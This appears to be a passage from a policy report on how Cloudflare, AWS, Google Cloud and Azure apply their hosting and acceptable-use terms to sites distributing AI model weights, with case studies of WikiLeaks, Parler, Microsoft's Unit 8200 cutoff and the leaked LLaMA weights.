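In at least some cases, Cloudflare serves a site without profiting from it. When a site that opposed LGBTQ+ rights paid for DDoS protection, the company gave all the fees to an organisation that supported those rights. Prince and Starzak say that free and paying customers face the same content rules.

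### A weight file on Cloudflare's storage

R2 is Cloudflare's object storage. The company's abuse page doesn't list R2 among the hosting products, but that list only gives examples. Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* (2026), last updated in June, include R2 in a group of products that "can be used to host content" and let Cloudflare remove anything stored there that it finds illegal or harmful "in our sole judgment". A weight file on R2 therefore falls under the hosting rules.

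The contract and the published policy differ in ways that matter for models. The policy and the abuse page prohibit content that "encourages the creation of" child sexual abuse material, while the contract's wording is "containing, promoting, or facilitating" child sexual exploitation. Suppose someone stores a LoRA (a small add-on file that adapts an image model) that was trained to produce sexual images of children. The file contains only numbers, so a ban on images alone might not cover it. "Facilitating" describes the file well, whereas "encourages" is a slightly odd description of it, although that word might fit the web page advertising the file.

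The word "facilitating" is also too broad. Read literally, it would cover any image model that a determined user could misuse, including many general-purpose ones. Cloudflare would presumably consider what the developer built the file for and how the distributor describes it, but the terms contain no such test.

Other dangerous models fit the list less well. A model tuned to write fraudulent emails could come under the contract's ban on content that seeks to "facilitate phishing". A model that gives unusually good help with making a biological weapon matches none of the named examples. Cloudflare could still remove it, because the examples are not exhaustive and "harmful" is a broad word, but neither the distributor nor anyone complaining could predict the decision from the text. Intellectual property is a much more familiar ground for removal, and it was the issue in 2023 when Meta's leaked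 LLaMA weights appeared on R2.

Automated checks do little to detect abusive models. Cloudflare has a free tool that compares customers' images with digital signatures of known abuse images and blocks matches. There is no image to compare in a weight file, so Cloudflare would probably learn about an abusive model from a complaint.

Prince and Starzak give the example of a shopping-cart platform that has millions of customers and keeps data in Workers KV, one of Cloudflare's storage products. If one of those customers breaks the hosting rules, Cloudflare "will not automatically terminate" the platform's use of the product. Prince and Starzak want restrictions to be as narrow as possible because they think the organisation closest to the content is best at judging it. A model hub on R2 would be in much the same position if one of its users uploaded a prohibited model.

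The contract gives the hub much less protection. Customers are "solely responsible" for what their own users do, and Cloudflare may suspend them over a suspected violation without notice. The penalty for storing harmful content can extend beyond storage to suspension or termination of "Cloudflare Services", which would include the CDN and the DDoS shield. A distributor that stored one prohibited file on R2 could thus lose the protection that Cloudflare is otherwise reluctant to withdraw. The shopping-cart example suggests that the company would seldom go that far with a large hub, but the hub would be relying on Cloudflare's usual practice rather than on a contractual right.

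Under the terms, former customers also "may be permitted" to retrieve their files for up to 30 days after a contract ends, though Cloudflare can still block harmful content. That would be enough time to move a few hundred gigabytes, but not a collection the size of Hugging Face's. A customer removed for harmful content can't count on this grace period.

A hub that stores its files elsewhere and uses only Cloudflare's CDN or DDoS protection comes under the lighter rule. Cloudflare would then act voluntarily against the LoRA from the earlier example only if the LoRA were illegal in the United States. The hub could argue that a file without images isn't child sexual abuse material, whatever its purpose, but it couldn't make that argument about sample images displayed next to the download button. If the complaint concerned copyright, Cloudflare would pass it to the hub and its storage company.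 If a model were lawful but dangerous, the published policy would give Cloudflare no ground for withdrawing its services.

Cloudflare also runs other developers' models on its own machines through Workers AI. The terms for that product cover "creating" harmful content as well as storing it.

### How the large-file rule changes a distributor's position

A rule about file size, which Cloudflare rewrote in May 2023, makes it harder for small distributors to choose freely between the two sets of rules, so the difference between them matters more.

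Cloudflare built its CDN for web pages, and for years section 2.8 of its standard contract restricted customers to that use. Kim explains in *Goodbye, section 2.8 and hello to Cloudflare's new terms of service* that people were disrupting the network by sending videos and other large files through the CDN from storage elsewhere. But section 2.8 applied to every product, including those Cloudflare had since designed for large files. In 2023, the company mistakenly slowed a customer's traffic because its own staff were confused about the terms.

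The new version applies only to the CDN. Customers may send large files through it if the files are hosted on a Cloudflare service such as R2, but files hosted elsewhere remain restricted. Enterprise customers are exempt. Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* (2025) state the rule for the Free, Pro and Business plans, and let the company limit a customer it merely suspects of serving "a disproportionate percentage" of large files hosted elsewhere. A site that distributes models would have trouble staying below any such threshold because weights make up nearly all the data it sends.

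One can infer from these rules that some small distributors now face stricter content rules, although Cloudflare never presented the change as having anything to do with content. A small distributor that wants Cloudflare to deliver its weights has to put them on R2, because the other two services that Kim names, Stream and Images, are for video and pictures. Storing the weights on R2 makes Cloudflare the origin host, which brings them under the stricter regime. Cloudflare can then remove a lawful model because it considers the model harmful, whereas before the move it would have acted only on illegality, sanctions or a legal order.

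R2's pricing also makes it attractive to distributors, because Cloudflare charges no egress fee. If people download a 10 GB model 10,000 times, they transfer 100,000 GB. At a hypothetical egress fee of five cents per gigabyte, another storage company would charge the distributor $5,000 for those transfers.

The distributor can avoid this arrangement by keeping its web pages behind Cloudflare and linking downloads directly to another company's storage. It then stays under the lighter rule but gives up Cloudflare's delivery for the weights. Before the 2023 change, section 2.8 already kept small distributors from using the CDN mainly for large files, so the change did not take away a right they had. It gave them one permitted way to do this, which is subject to the hosting rules.

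This is a little perverse if the aim is to limit harm, because a big hub with an enterprise contract can send its models to millions of people under the lighter rule, while a hobbyist with a dozen models faces the stricter one. But the stricter rule does allow a more precise response, since Cloudflare can delete one file from R2 and leave the distributor's other files alone.

### The Anti-Defamation League's seven complaints

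Critics of Cloudflare mostly attack the lighter rule. In May 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, published *Keeping the Lights On*, the most detailed recent attempt to test that rule. Researchers identified seven sites that used Cloudflare's services and reported them through the company's complaint form.

Two of the sites, WatchPeopleDie and Documenting Reality, were forums for real footage of killings. A third was the largest forum for incels ("involuntary celibates"), where members celebrate men who committed mass murder out of hatred for women. FashFront, a neo-Nazi forum with about 800 active users, started in June 2025 as a successor to Iron March, which Cloudflare was still serving in 2017. American Futurist published neo-Nazi propaganda and had founders from the Atomwaffen Division, a violent neo-Nazi group. The remaining two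 distributed propaganda for the Islamic State.

The ADL's main example is WatchPeopleDie, a forum that claims about five million registered users. The ADL links its users to six attacks in just over two years that killed 12 people and injured 134. The study describes five of these, which account for all the deaths but only 38 of the injuries. The strength of the connection varies. The attacker who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had posted videos of her guns on the forum and called her viewing of violent footage an addiction. A 12-year-old in Finland had searched the forum for a video celebrating school shootings. The ADL calls the pattern a correlation. People already drawn to violence would seek out such a forum, so their presence there doesn't show how many of them it changed.

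The seven complaints had these results:

- Three received no substantive answer.
- In reply to one, Cloudflare referred the ADL to the site's hosting company, citing its own pass-through role.
- For both Islamic State sites, Cloudflare asked for more evidence of abuse.
- Cloudflare acted against American Futurist, then reversed itself and restored service.

The complaint form had no category for terrorism, extremism or graphic violence, so the nearest fit was "Violent Threats and Harassment". Outsiders can't easily tell how typical these results are. Cloudflare publishes figures on abuse twice a year, partly to comply with the DSA. But the ADL points out that the figures for pass-through services cover only complaints from governments and complaints about technical abuse. Cloudflare says most of the complaints it receives are about pass-through services.

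The seven cases that the ADL treats as one failure raise two separate problems. Cloudflare's rules already exclude sanctioned organisations, and the United States has designated the Islamic State as a terrorist group. If the group runs those two sites, Cloudflare is failing to enforce its policy by keeping them, and the policy doesn't need to be rewritten. Cloudflare may have wanted to know who ran the sites, since a researcher's archive could contain much of the same footage. But both homepages prominently displayed the group's symbols and propaganda, which should have been enough for Cloudflare to start an investigation without more help from the complainant.

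The other five sites are probably lawful in the United States, at least for the most part, and the policy worked as Cloudflare intended in those cases. American Futurist is the exception. The ADL gives no explanation from Cloudflare for dropping or restoring it. Restoring the site fits the published rules better than removing it did, unless Cloudflare had found something illegal. Either way, a customer reading the policy could not have foreseen both decisions.

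A model distributor's case would usually resemble those of the five lawful sites. People would be asking Cloudflare to withdraw its services over something legal that they consider dangerous, and judging by this record, they should expect no reply or a referral.

### Whether a cached copy is a stored copy

The ADL rejects the idea of a pass-through service. Cloudflare's CDN keeps copies of these sites on its own servers and delivers them to visitors, which the ADL considers storage. In the ADL's *Cloudflare Fails to Prevent Its Services from Being Used by Websites* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the study, its senior vice president Oren Segal called the company's neutrality a "fiction" and a choice.

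Cloudflare's standing response to such complaints is that it cannot remove from the internet what it doesn't host. It forwards a complaint to the site's operator and the hosting company, and tells the host which machine holds the content. For some kinds of complaint, the sender can ask Cloudflare not to notify the operator. Cloudflare also argues that withdrawing protection against attacks makes the wider internet less secure, and that American and European law treat caching differently from hosting.

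The ADL is factually right, because a cached file is stored for as long as it stays in the cache. But this doesn't settle what Cloudflare should do. If Cloudflare deleted a cached weight file and changed nothing else, the next request would cache a new copy, so the deletion would delay one download by a few seconds or minutes.

Cloudflare understates what it can do. It can block a piece of content in one country when a court there orders it to, so it has an option between doing nothing and dropping the customer. It could presumably refuse to deliver a single weight file in the same way, though the hub would still have the original and could offer it through another network. So Cloudflare technically has a choice, as Segal says, and objections to blocking have to rest on the risk of error, the precedent, and the question of who should decide.

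The ADL's second argument is that extremist sites often use "bulletproof" hosts, offshore companies that attract customers by ignoring complaints and the law. Forwarding a complaint to such a host achieves nothing, and a site devoted to terrorism won't moderate itself. Cloudflare's system depends on someone who receives the complaint acting in good faith, and for these sites there may be no one who will. This is a serious objection, but the ADL doesn't identify the hosts of its seven sites, so it hasn't shown how many of them use bulletproof hosting.

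It applies to few of the best-known model distributors. Hugging Face has staff who remove models and stores its files with Amazon, so a complaint forwarded by Cloudflare would reach two companies that could act on it. The situation would be different for a site that existed only to distribute models for making abuse images and kept them with a bulletproof host. The ADL makes a similar distinction. It accepts a "scalpel approach" for sites that mix harmful and harmless material, and wants Cloudflare to withdraw completely only from sites devoted to violence and harm.

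The ADL goes further and calls withdrawal the only effective way to "turn off the lights" on such sites. Writing for the research network GNET in 2023, Seán Looney made the milder claim that CDNs are promising points of leverage against terrorist content. His claim is probably more accurate, since Kiwi Farms went offline only after other companies had followed Cloudflare in dropping it, and it later came back.

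The ADL nevertheless wants Cloudflare to prohibit sites whose primary purpose is to spread hatred, extremism or terrorism, whichever product they use. Its affiliate JLens, an investment adviser, took the demand to shareholders, urging them to withhold their votes from two directors at the annual meeting on 30 June (JLens, 2026). JLens asked for an acceptable-use policy in line with Amazon's, an independent review of sanctions screening and a full count of pass-through complaints. It also asked who would handle abuse reports after Cloudflare's job cuts in May. JLens acknowledged that the company's founders control a majority of the votes, so the campaign could not replace any directors, although it could embarrass the board.

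A ban based on a site's "primary purpose" would have little effect on a general model hub. It might affect a specialised one if Cloudflare extended it from extremism to other harms. Cloudflare would then have to decide what a collection of models is mainly for, which is harder than recognising an Islamic State newspaper.

### The sanctions review and the terror victims' lawsuit

Legal pressure could change Cloudflare's behavior more than criticism has, but it has had little effect so far. According to the ADL, Cloudflare told the US Treasury in 2019 that it might have violated sanctions, in part by serving people sanctioned over their involvement with terrorist groups. Cloudflare's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its February annual report, describes any violations as inadvertent and the Treasury's review as still open. The ADL, citing Cloudflare's next quarterly filing, reports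 that the Treasury closed the review in April 2026 without penalties or further action.

That outcome removes the threat of a fine over what Cloudflare disclosed. It doesn't show that the company's screening works, and the ADL found the two Islamic State sites on its network at about the same time. Sanctions could also bar some model distributors from Cloudflare, but they depend on who the customer is, not on how dangerous its model is.

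The lawsuit concerns an attack on a synagogue in Jerusalem in 2014. In November 2024 dozens of victims and relatives sued Cloudflare under the Anti-Terrorism Act for protecting the website of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. They say that Cloudflare "aided and abetted" the attack by knowingly serving the group. The case was still going on when the ADL published its study in May 2026.

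Courts have recently reached different results on similar claims. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington let victims of an Iraqi militia proceed with claims against major drug and medical-device makers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drugmakers Must Face Claims They Aided Iraqi Terrorist Group* (2026). The judges found it plausible that the companies' participation had been "conscious, voluntary, and culpable". In March a federal court in New York rejected claims against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit’s Decision* describes that ruling as part of a trend. The plaintiffs suing Cloudflare have to connect a website's protection against cyberattacks to a particular killing, which looks hard to prove. The victim of a crime committed with an open-weight model would have to prove a similar connection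 to hold the hub's CDN responsible, and could not use this statute at all unless the crime was an act of international terrorism.

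## Amazon Web Services: broad terms and the removals of WikiLeaks and Parler

AWS has one list of prohibitions for everything it sells, whereas Cloudflare's rules vary by product. A model hub that stores weights on S3, delivers them through CloudFront and rents machines for inference must therefore follow the same rules for all three. AWS also holds the lasting copy of Hugging Face's models, which makes its terms unusually important to anyone who distributes AI models. AWS removed WikiLeaks in December 2010 and Parler in January 2021 for breaking earlier versions of these terms.

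### Six prohibitions

AWS's acceptable-use policy dates from July 2021 and is very short. Customers may not use the services:

- for illegal or fraudulent activity
- to violate other people's rights
- to threaten, incite or encourage violence, terrorism or other serious harm
- for content or activity that promotes child sexual exploitation or abuse
- to break into, damage or disrupt anyone's computers, networks or software
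- to send spam or help others send it

The items on illegality and rights are the broadest. AWS doesn't specify whose law counts, and "the rights of others" could mean copyright, privacy or a right not to appear in fake pornography. The item on violence is narrower than it looks, because its verbs all describe saying something or urging someone on, and a file of model weights does neither, whatever people later do with it.

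Only the child abuse item mentions content. The security item covers acts, such as breaking into a network, but doesn't mention tools for them. The spam item covers helping others send junk mail, so a model built to write spam may fit the list better than one built to write viruses.

All six prohibitions also apply to customers who "facilitate or allow others" to break them. AWS's customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, is stricter. It treats any use of the services that a customer permits, assists or facilitates as the customer's own, so a hub with thousands of uploaders is treated as having made every upload itself. A customer that learns of a user's violation must also suspend that user immediately.

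Under the policy, when AWS decides whether a customer has broken the rules, it may consider the customer's ability and willingness to comply, including its procedures for finding and removing prohibited content. A hub with moderators can therefore argue that one bad upload isn't a breach by the hub. But AWS doesn't have to consider this, so a hub can't insist on it as a defence.

The policy doesn't mention AI models. AWS has a separate Responsible AI Policy, which prohibits non-consensual sexual imagery, unauthorised impersonation and harm to minors, among other things. It applies to the AI services that AWS provides, including models from other developers, some of them Chinese. It doesn't cover weights that a hub stores on S3 as ordinary files.

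### How quickly AWS can act

A hub needs to know whether AWS will take down one model or the whole account, and how much time it would have to respond. Both answers are in AWS's customer agreement and its service terms of May 2026.

| Action | Grounds | Notice | The customer's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or block particular content | AWS reasonably believes that it breaks the law, someone's rights or a material term | Two business days for the customer to act first; none for illegal content or on a government order or request | The rest stay up |
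| Suspend part or all of the account | Material breach, possible liability, fraud, or a security risk to AWS or anyone else | Takes effect as soon as AWS gives notice | Stay in storage |
| Close the account for a breach | A breach that the customer hasn't fixed within 30 days, or one that it can't fix | 30 days, or none if the problem can't be fixed | No promised time to retrieve them |
| Close the account to comply with the law or a government request | The law or the request | None | No promised time to retrieve them |
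| Close the account for any other reason | None needed | 30 days | A further 30 days to retrieve them, if the customer has paid |

The two-day procedure for particular content suits a hub best, because it affects one file and gives the hub's staff time to review it. If AWS can't isolate the content, it may suspend services, but only as far as that problem requires. The service terms override the customer agreement where they conflict, so a hub could argue that a complaint about one model has to go through the two-day procedure and can't justify an immediate suspension. AWS could answer that there is no conflict, because the agreement gives it a separate right to suspend for a material breach.

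AWS can close a customer's account without any breach if it gives a month's notice. A hub that loses its account this way has 60 days in total to move. Hugging Face would have enough bandwidth to copy its files in that time, but it would first need to find another company with room for them. Suing would recover little, because AWS excludes liability for downtime and lost profits and caps most other claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

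AWS can also close an account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A request does not have the legal force of a court order, and a provider that wanted to act only on legal orders would not reserve this right.

### WikiLeaks, December 2010

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. It came under DDoS attack within hours and moved to Amazon's cloud, whose network was large enough to absorb the traffic. Amazon stopped hosting it on 1 December.

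Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had called for WikiLeaks to go offline. In a statement in PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010), he said that Amazon had told his staff of its decision that morning. He urged every other company hosting WikiLeaks to do the same, and promised to ask Amazon about the extent of its relationship with the site.

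Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted it to remove WikiLeaks. According to the company's statement in CRN's *Amazon*, the DDoS attacks weren't the reason either, because it had defended against them successfully. It relied on a clause in which customers guarantee that they own or control all the rights to their content, and that using it "will not cause injury to any person or entity". According to *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown* (2010), Amazon argued that WikiLeaks didn't own the cables and was putting human rights workers at risk.

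Amazon's argument about injury relied on a prediction about documents that WikiLeaks had mostly not yet published. Amazon found it implausible that WikiLeaks could have carefully redacted 250,000 documents, but WikiLeaks had published only 272 of them by 30 November. Amazon's argument about rights didn't depend on a prediction, but it would apply to almost any newspaper that prints a leaked document.

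Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much Lieberman influenced the decision. The timing makes the company's denial hard to accept in full, but it could also have reached the senator's conclusion by reading its own terms. Kevin Bankston of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told PBS NewsHour that Amazon was entitled to choose what it publishes, but that its removal of political speech "under informal pressure" was disappointing. John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, objected that much of the site had nothing to do with the leaks. That objection would be stronger for a model hub, because most of its models would usually have no connection with the disputed one.

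WikiLeaks seems to have had little or no warning. Its site was unreachable for parts of Wednesday morning and afternoon, according to PBS's *Can WikiLeaks Be Stopped*. Gruber (2010), who thought Amazon should obey the law and not a politician, noted the same day that the site was already back. WikiLeaks then lost its DNS provider, EveryDNS, which said the attacks were harming its other customers, and the site came back at a Swiss address. When a French minister called on companies not to host the cables, WikiLeaks moved them from a French host to a server owned by Sweden's Pirate Party.

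AWS has since dropped the promise about injury from its main customer agreement. The old wording remains in AWS's Site Terms, which cover material that people post on Amazon's own website. The promise about rights is still in the customer agreement, so a distributor who stores leaked weights on S3 is in breach whether or not the model is dangerous.

### Parler, January 2021

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. It claimed 15 million accounts and promised in its guidelines to keep removals to a minimum. In the weeks before suspending the network, AWS reported to Parler 98 posts that it said clearly encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021 Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol. AWS spoke to Parler by phone on 8 January and again the next morning. It then sent a letter saying it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January, which left Parler little more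 than a day to find another provider.

The letter, which BuzzFeed News published in full, focuses much more on Parler's moderation than on any single post. AWS complained that Parler had left up much of what AWS had reported, and that its chief executive, John Matze, had said publicly that he didn't feel responsible. Parler had offered to moderate more actively with volunteers, but AWS replied that they couldn't keep up with the growing number of violent posts. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move to other servers.

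AWS was under pressure from employees who had publicly called for a ban or filed internal complaints, and Apple and Google had also acted against Parler's app. But AWS gave up a customer paying more than $300,000 a month. Its doubts about the volunteers also look reasonable, because Parler later admitted in court to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal judge in Seattle, Barbara Rothstein, to restore its service while the case went ahead. She refused ten days later. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) gives her reasons. Parler had accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to suppress a competitor, since Twitter carried similar posts and kept its service, but Parler offered no evidence that the two companies had even discussed it. AWS also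 wasn't yet hosting Twitter's feed, so it couldn't have suspended it.

The contract claim matters more for other customers. Parler relied on a clause that let either side end the agreement if the other left a material breach unfixed for 30 days. Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend for any breach. Parler had never denied that posts on its site broke the acceptable-use policy, so she found that Parler was unlikely to win.

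She accepted that Parler's losses might be irreparable but noted that the company had admitted money could make up for much of the harm. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host incitement so soon after the riot. Her order was not a final judgment on Parler's claims, and it didn't address free speech, because the First Amendment restricts governments and Parler had made no claim under it.

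A hub would be in a better position than Parler if it could deny the breach. The policy Parler had accepted prohibited "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use, including content that was "otherwise objectionable", which would cover almost any controversial model. The July 2021 policy doesn't contain those words. AWS has also narrowed its right to terminate. A breach must now be material to justify suspension, and AWS can close the account for it immediately only if the customer can't fix the problem. Rothstein treated the difference between suspension and termination as unimportant because the old contract allowed both on the same grounds. Under the current terms, that difference would affect whether the customer could come back, but AWS could still have taken Parler offline that Sunday night.

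Matze had predicted that rebuilding might take up to a week. On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones page through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). The social network returned on 15 February, 36 days after the suspension (*Parler, a social network that attracted Trump fans, returns online*, 2021). Its new host was SkySilk, a Los Angeles company whose chief executive said it did not condone hate but advocated "the right to private judgment" (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*).

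Parler returned with new guidelines and a promise to remove incitement, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. It had therefore committed to what AWS had asked for in January. Posts from before the suspension seemed to have disappeared, according to WISH-TV's *Parler comes back online 1 month after going dark*, but AWS may still have preserved them.

Parler was down for five weeks and WikiLeaks for a few hours, partly because the sites were so different. WikiLeaks had a collection of documents that any web server could hold, while Parler had millions of accounts and constantly changing feeds, and few large companies would host it at the time. A model hub, with its accounts, search and download pages, would have the same difficulties as Parler.

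### Four models on AWS storage

Suppose that a hub stores its users' models on S3 and AWS receives a complaint about one of them.

The easiest case is a LoRA tuned to produce sexual images of children. Offering it for download promotes child sexual exploitation on any ordinary reading of the clause, which applies whether or not a particular country's law treats the weights themselves as illegal. AWS would only have to decide whether the file does what the complaint alleges. If the file is illegal, AWS can remove it without warning, and a hub that knowingly kept it would put its whole account at risk.

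The text is much less clear about a LoRA that makes sexual images of a real adult without consent. AWS's Responsible AI Policy mentions such images, but it applies only to AWS's own AI services. For a stored file, AWS would have to rely on the clause about "the rights of others" and decide whether the hub that offers the file violates those rights, or only the person who makes an image with it. The same clause is the natural one to use against nudify sites, which make fake nude pictures from photographs of real people. Some of these sites have run on AWS.

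The AWS policy prohibits using AWS, or letting others use it, to violate the security of a computer. This wording does not clearly cover a hub that distributes a model tuned to write malware. Someone who downloads the model and attacks a company from a laptop has used AWS for the download but not for the attack. AWS could reasonably say that the download was a step in the attack and that the hub facilitated it. The hub could reply that AWS would then also have to ban the software that security professionals use to test networks, since criminals can download that too. The hub's argument fails if it runs the model for users on rented AWS machines, because the malware is then generated on AWS itself.

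AWS has an easier route in the customer agreement, which lets it suspend any use that "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party", even if no attack has occurred. A model that reliably wrote working malware would probably pose such a risk, and so might a very capable general model that its developer never intended for hacking.

The last case is a general model with its refusals removed. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. The altered model doesn't promote anything, and people use such models for fiction, research and ordinary questions that the original refused. None of the six prohibitions clearly covers it. AWS could call it a security risk or a source of possible liability, but it must "reasonably determine" this before suspending a hub, and the hub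 could dispute that the removal of refusals is enough. AWS would have a stronger position if it ended the contract with 30 days' notice and gave no reason.

AWS's case for suspending a model hub would depend largely on how the hub's page describes the model. According to TechCentral, AWS justifies suspensions with public material such as screenshots, not with data stored on its servers. That worked with Parler, whose posts were public text, but it gives people who upload models a reason to describe their files blandly. A LoRA advertised for making abuse images is easy to act against, while the same file under a dull name may stay up until somebody runs it.

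### The terms of Google Cloud and Azure

Google's and Microsoft's cloud terms would lead to somewhat different decisions about the same files.

| Model stored by the hub | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for child abuse images | Clearly covered | Clearly covered | Covered through the law and others' rights |
| Tuned for sexual images of a real adult | Possibly, through others' rights | Named in the policy | Possibly, through the law or others' rights |
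| Tuned to write malware | Arguable; easier if AWS also runs it | Arguable, as a "destructive" item | Probably, as help with unauthorised access |
| General model without refusals | No clear ground | No clear ground | No clear ground |

Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy lists "Non-consensual Explicit Imagery" among its prohibited purposes, a term that fits a LoRA of a real person better than anything in AWS's list. It also forbids customers to distribute viruses "or other items of a destructive or deceptive nature". A model that writes viruses could count as a destructive item, even though it is not itself a virus.

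Microsoft's list of prohibited uses for its online services, which include Azure, doesn't mention child abuse, violence or terrorism. Only its general bans on breaking the law and violating the rights of others cover them. Its rule on hacking is broader than AWS's. Customers may not use the service to help "anyone" gain unauthorised access to a computer, which seems to cover helping someone who downloads a model and attacks from a laptop. The list mentions AI model weights only to bar customers from extracting those of Microsoft's own services. As at AWS, a separate code of conduct governs the AI services the company provides.

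Azure customers have better protection against a sudden loss of service than AWS customers. Microsoft promises to suspend only as much as is reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. Its subscription agreement, which dates from 2019 and is still on its website, gives paying customers 60 days after a suspension to fix the cause before Microsoft may close the subscription and delete their data, while AWS allows 30 days. But Microsoft may also close a subscription after more than two suspensions in a year, which is a real danger for a hub whose users keep uploading prohibited models.

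### Termination for what a customer does

WikiLeaks and Parler lost service over material that anyone could read on their sites. A provider can also withdraw service because of what a customer does with it in private, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it cut off part of its service to an Israeli military intelligence unit.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit, known as Unit 8200, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He cited a ban on using Microsoft's technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which he said was part of the standard terms.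 Microsoft's current acceptable-use list doesn't mention surveillance, so the ban presumably comes from the item on other people's rights or from terms elsewhere.

Smith wrote that Microsoft had reviewed its own financial records, internal documents and messages rather than the recordings, because it had promised customers not to access their content in such investigations. This material showed how much storage the unit was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain itself.

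The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other business with Israel, including cybersecurity work. *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) reports that Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups in asking the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The decision may have come too late to stop the surveillance, because the unit seems to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to Guardian reporting quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions.

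A provider that ends service over content acts against the publisher and affects everyone who wanted the material, while one that acts over use can single out the customer who causes harm. With AI models, the provider would leave a general model on the hub and close the account of someone who rents machines to run it for fraud. This is fairer to the hub and to the model's other users, but it works only while the harmful use happens on the provider's machines.

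A use-based rule is also harder to enforce. Anyone can open a hub's page and report what is on it, but a provider that respects its customers' privacy usually can't see what they do with a model. Microsoft looked into a large, well-known customer only after leaks to journalists. A fraudster who rents a few machines is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

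## Leaked LLaMA weights on Cloudflare's storage, 2023

In March 2023 Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, stored a leaked copy of Meta's language model LLaMA on Cloudflare R2 and published a script that let anyone download it. Meta responded by sending a copyright notice to GitHub, the code-sharing site where Presser had put the script. Storage companies routinely delete files over copyright, but this case was less simple because it is unclear whether Meta had any copyright in the weights, and the same files were available elsewhere for free.

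### From 4chan to R2

Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the model, but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, for non-commercial use. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders also pass pieces to one another, so no single company holds the copy. Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak, Fortune (2023) reported.

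Presser, whose username is shawwn, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge and later published the transcript. He started the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files he already had and found a working link to Meta's servers. Meta had sent the link to an approved researcher, who seems to have included it in the torrent by accident. Presser used it to download the weights at up to 220 megabytes a second. He was experimenting with the model about half an hour later, and he told everyone about the link.

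Meta closed the link within two hours. Presser (2023) kept a log that night on the GitHub page for his script, *llama-dl*. The link had stopped working by 2:43 a.m. Central time on 5 March. By 3:58 a.m., 75 minutes later, he had copied everything to R2 and pointed the script there, though he told The Verge it took 90 minutes. Most of this account depends on Presser alone, but he wrote the log as events happened and was not trying to hide anything.

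### What a thousand downloads would have cost

Presser chose R2 because it charges no egress fees. He had found those fees to be one of the biggest obstacles when he tried to distribute a large model for an earlier project, which taught OpenAI's GPT-2 to play chess. He had since seen somebody else use R2 to give away a model.

The four LLaMA models together contain about 117 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, they take up 235 GB, which matches the size of the files. AWS's list price for sending data to the internet was roughly nine cents a gigabyte, with discounts for large volumes.

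| Full downloads | Data sent | Egress at nine cents per GB | Egress on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235 GB | About $21 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 235,000 GB | About $21,000 before discounts | $0 |

Someone who wanted only the smallest model would have downloaded about 13 GB, costing the distributor little more than a dollar. But a thousand full downloads is a reasonable guess. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and he assumed that thousands of people had used the script, although he gave no count. He also said that egress fees for millions of downloads would normally be thousands of dollars. He must have meant much smaller files, because a million full copies of LLaMA would have cost about $21 million at the list price.

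On R2, Presser had to pay only for storage, which for 235 GB is a few dollars a month, and Cloudflare bore the cost of delivery. Other people's software soon depended on his copy. Dalai, a program that installed LLaMA on personal computers, fetched the weights from it, and Dalai's developer, cocktailpeanut, called it the "llama-dl CDN" in *Releases*. Early versions downloaded everything again each time somebody ran the installer. If R2 had charged an ordinary egress fee, Presser would have paid for these repeated downloads, including those by people retrying a failed installation.

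The same pricing also attracted legitimate distributors. *Cloudflare R2 For Model Distribution*, a forum discussion, describes how the distributors of Argos Translate's translation models moved all their downloads to R2 because it was fast and free. Cloudflare also promoted R2's pricing to AI companies, with a testimonial from the image generator Leonardo.ai calling it "unbeatable".

Free egress also made R2 harder to replace than ordinary storage for a hobbyist giving away large files, so he would lose more if Cloudflare withdrew. Presser could have stored 235 GB almost anywhere for a few dollars, but he couldn't have let thousands of strangers download it from most of those places. The main free alternatives were the torrent and Hugging Face, where users had also uploaded the weights. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, and it did.

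### The notice to GitHub

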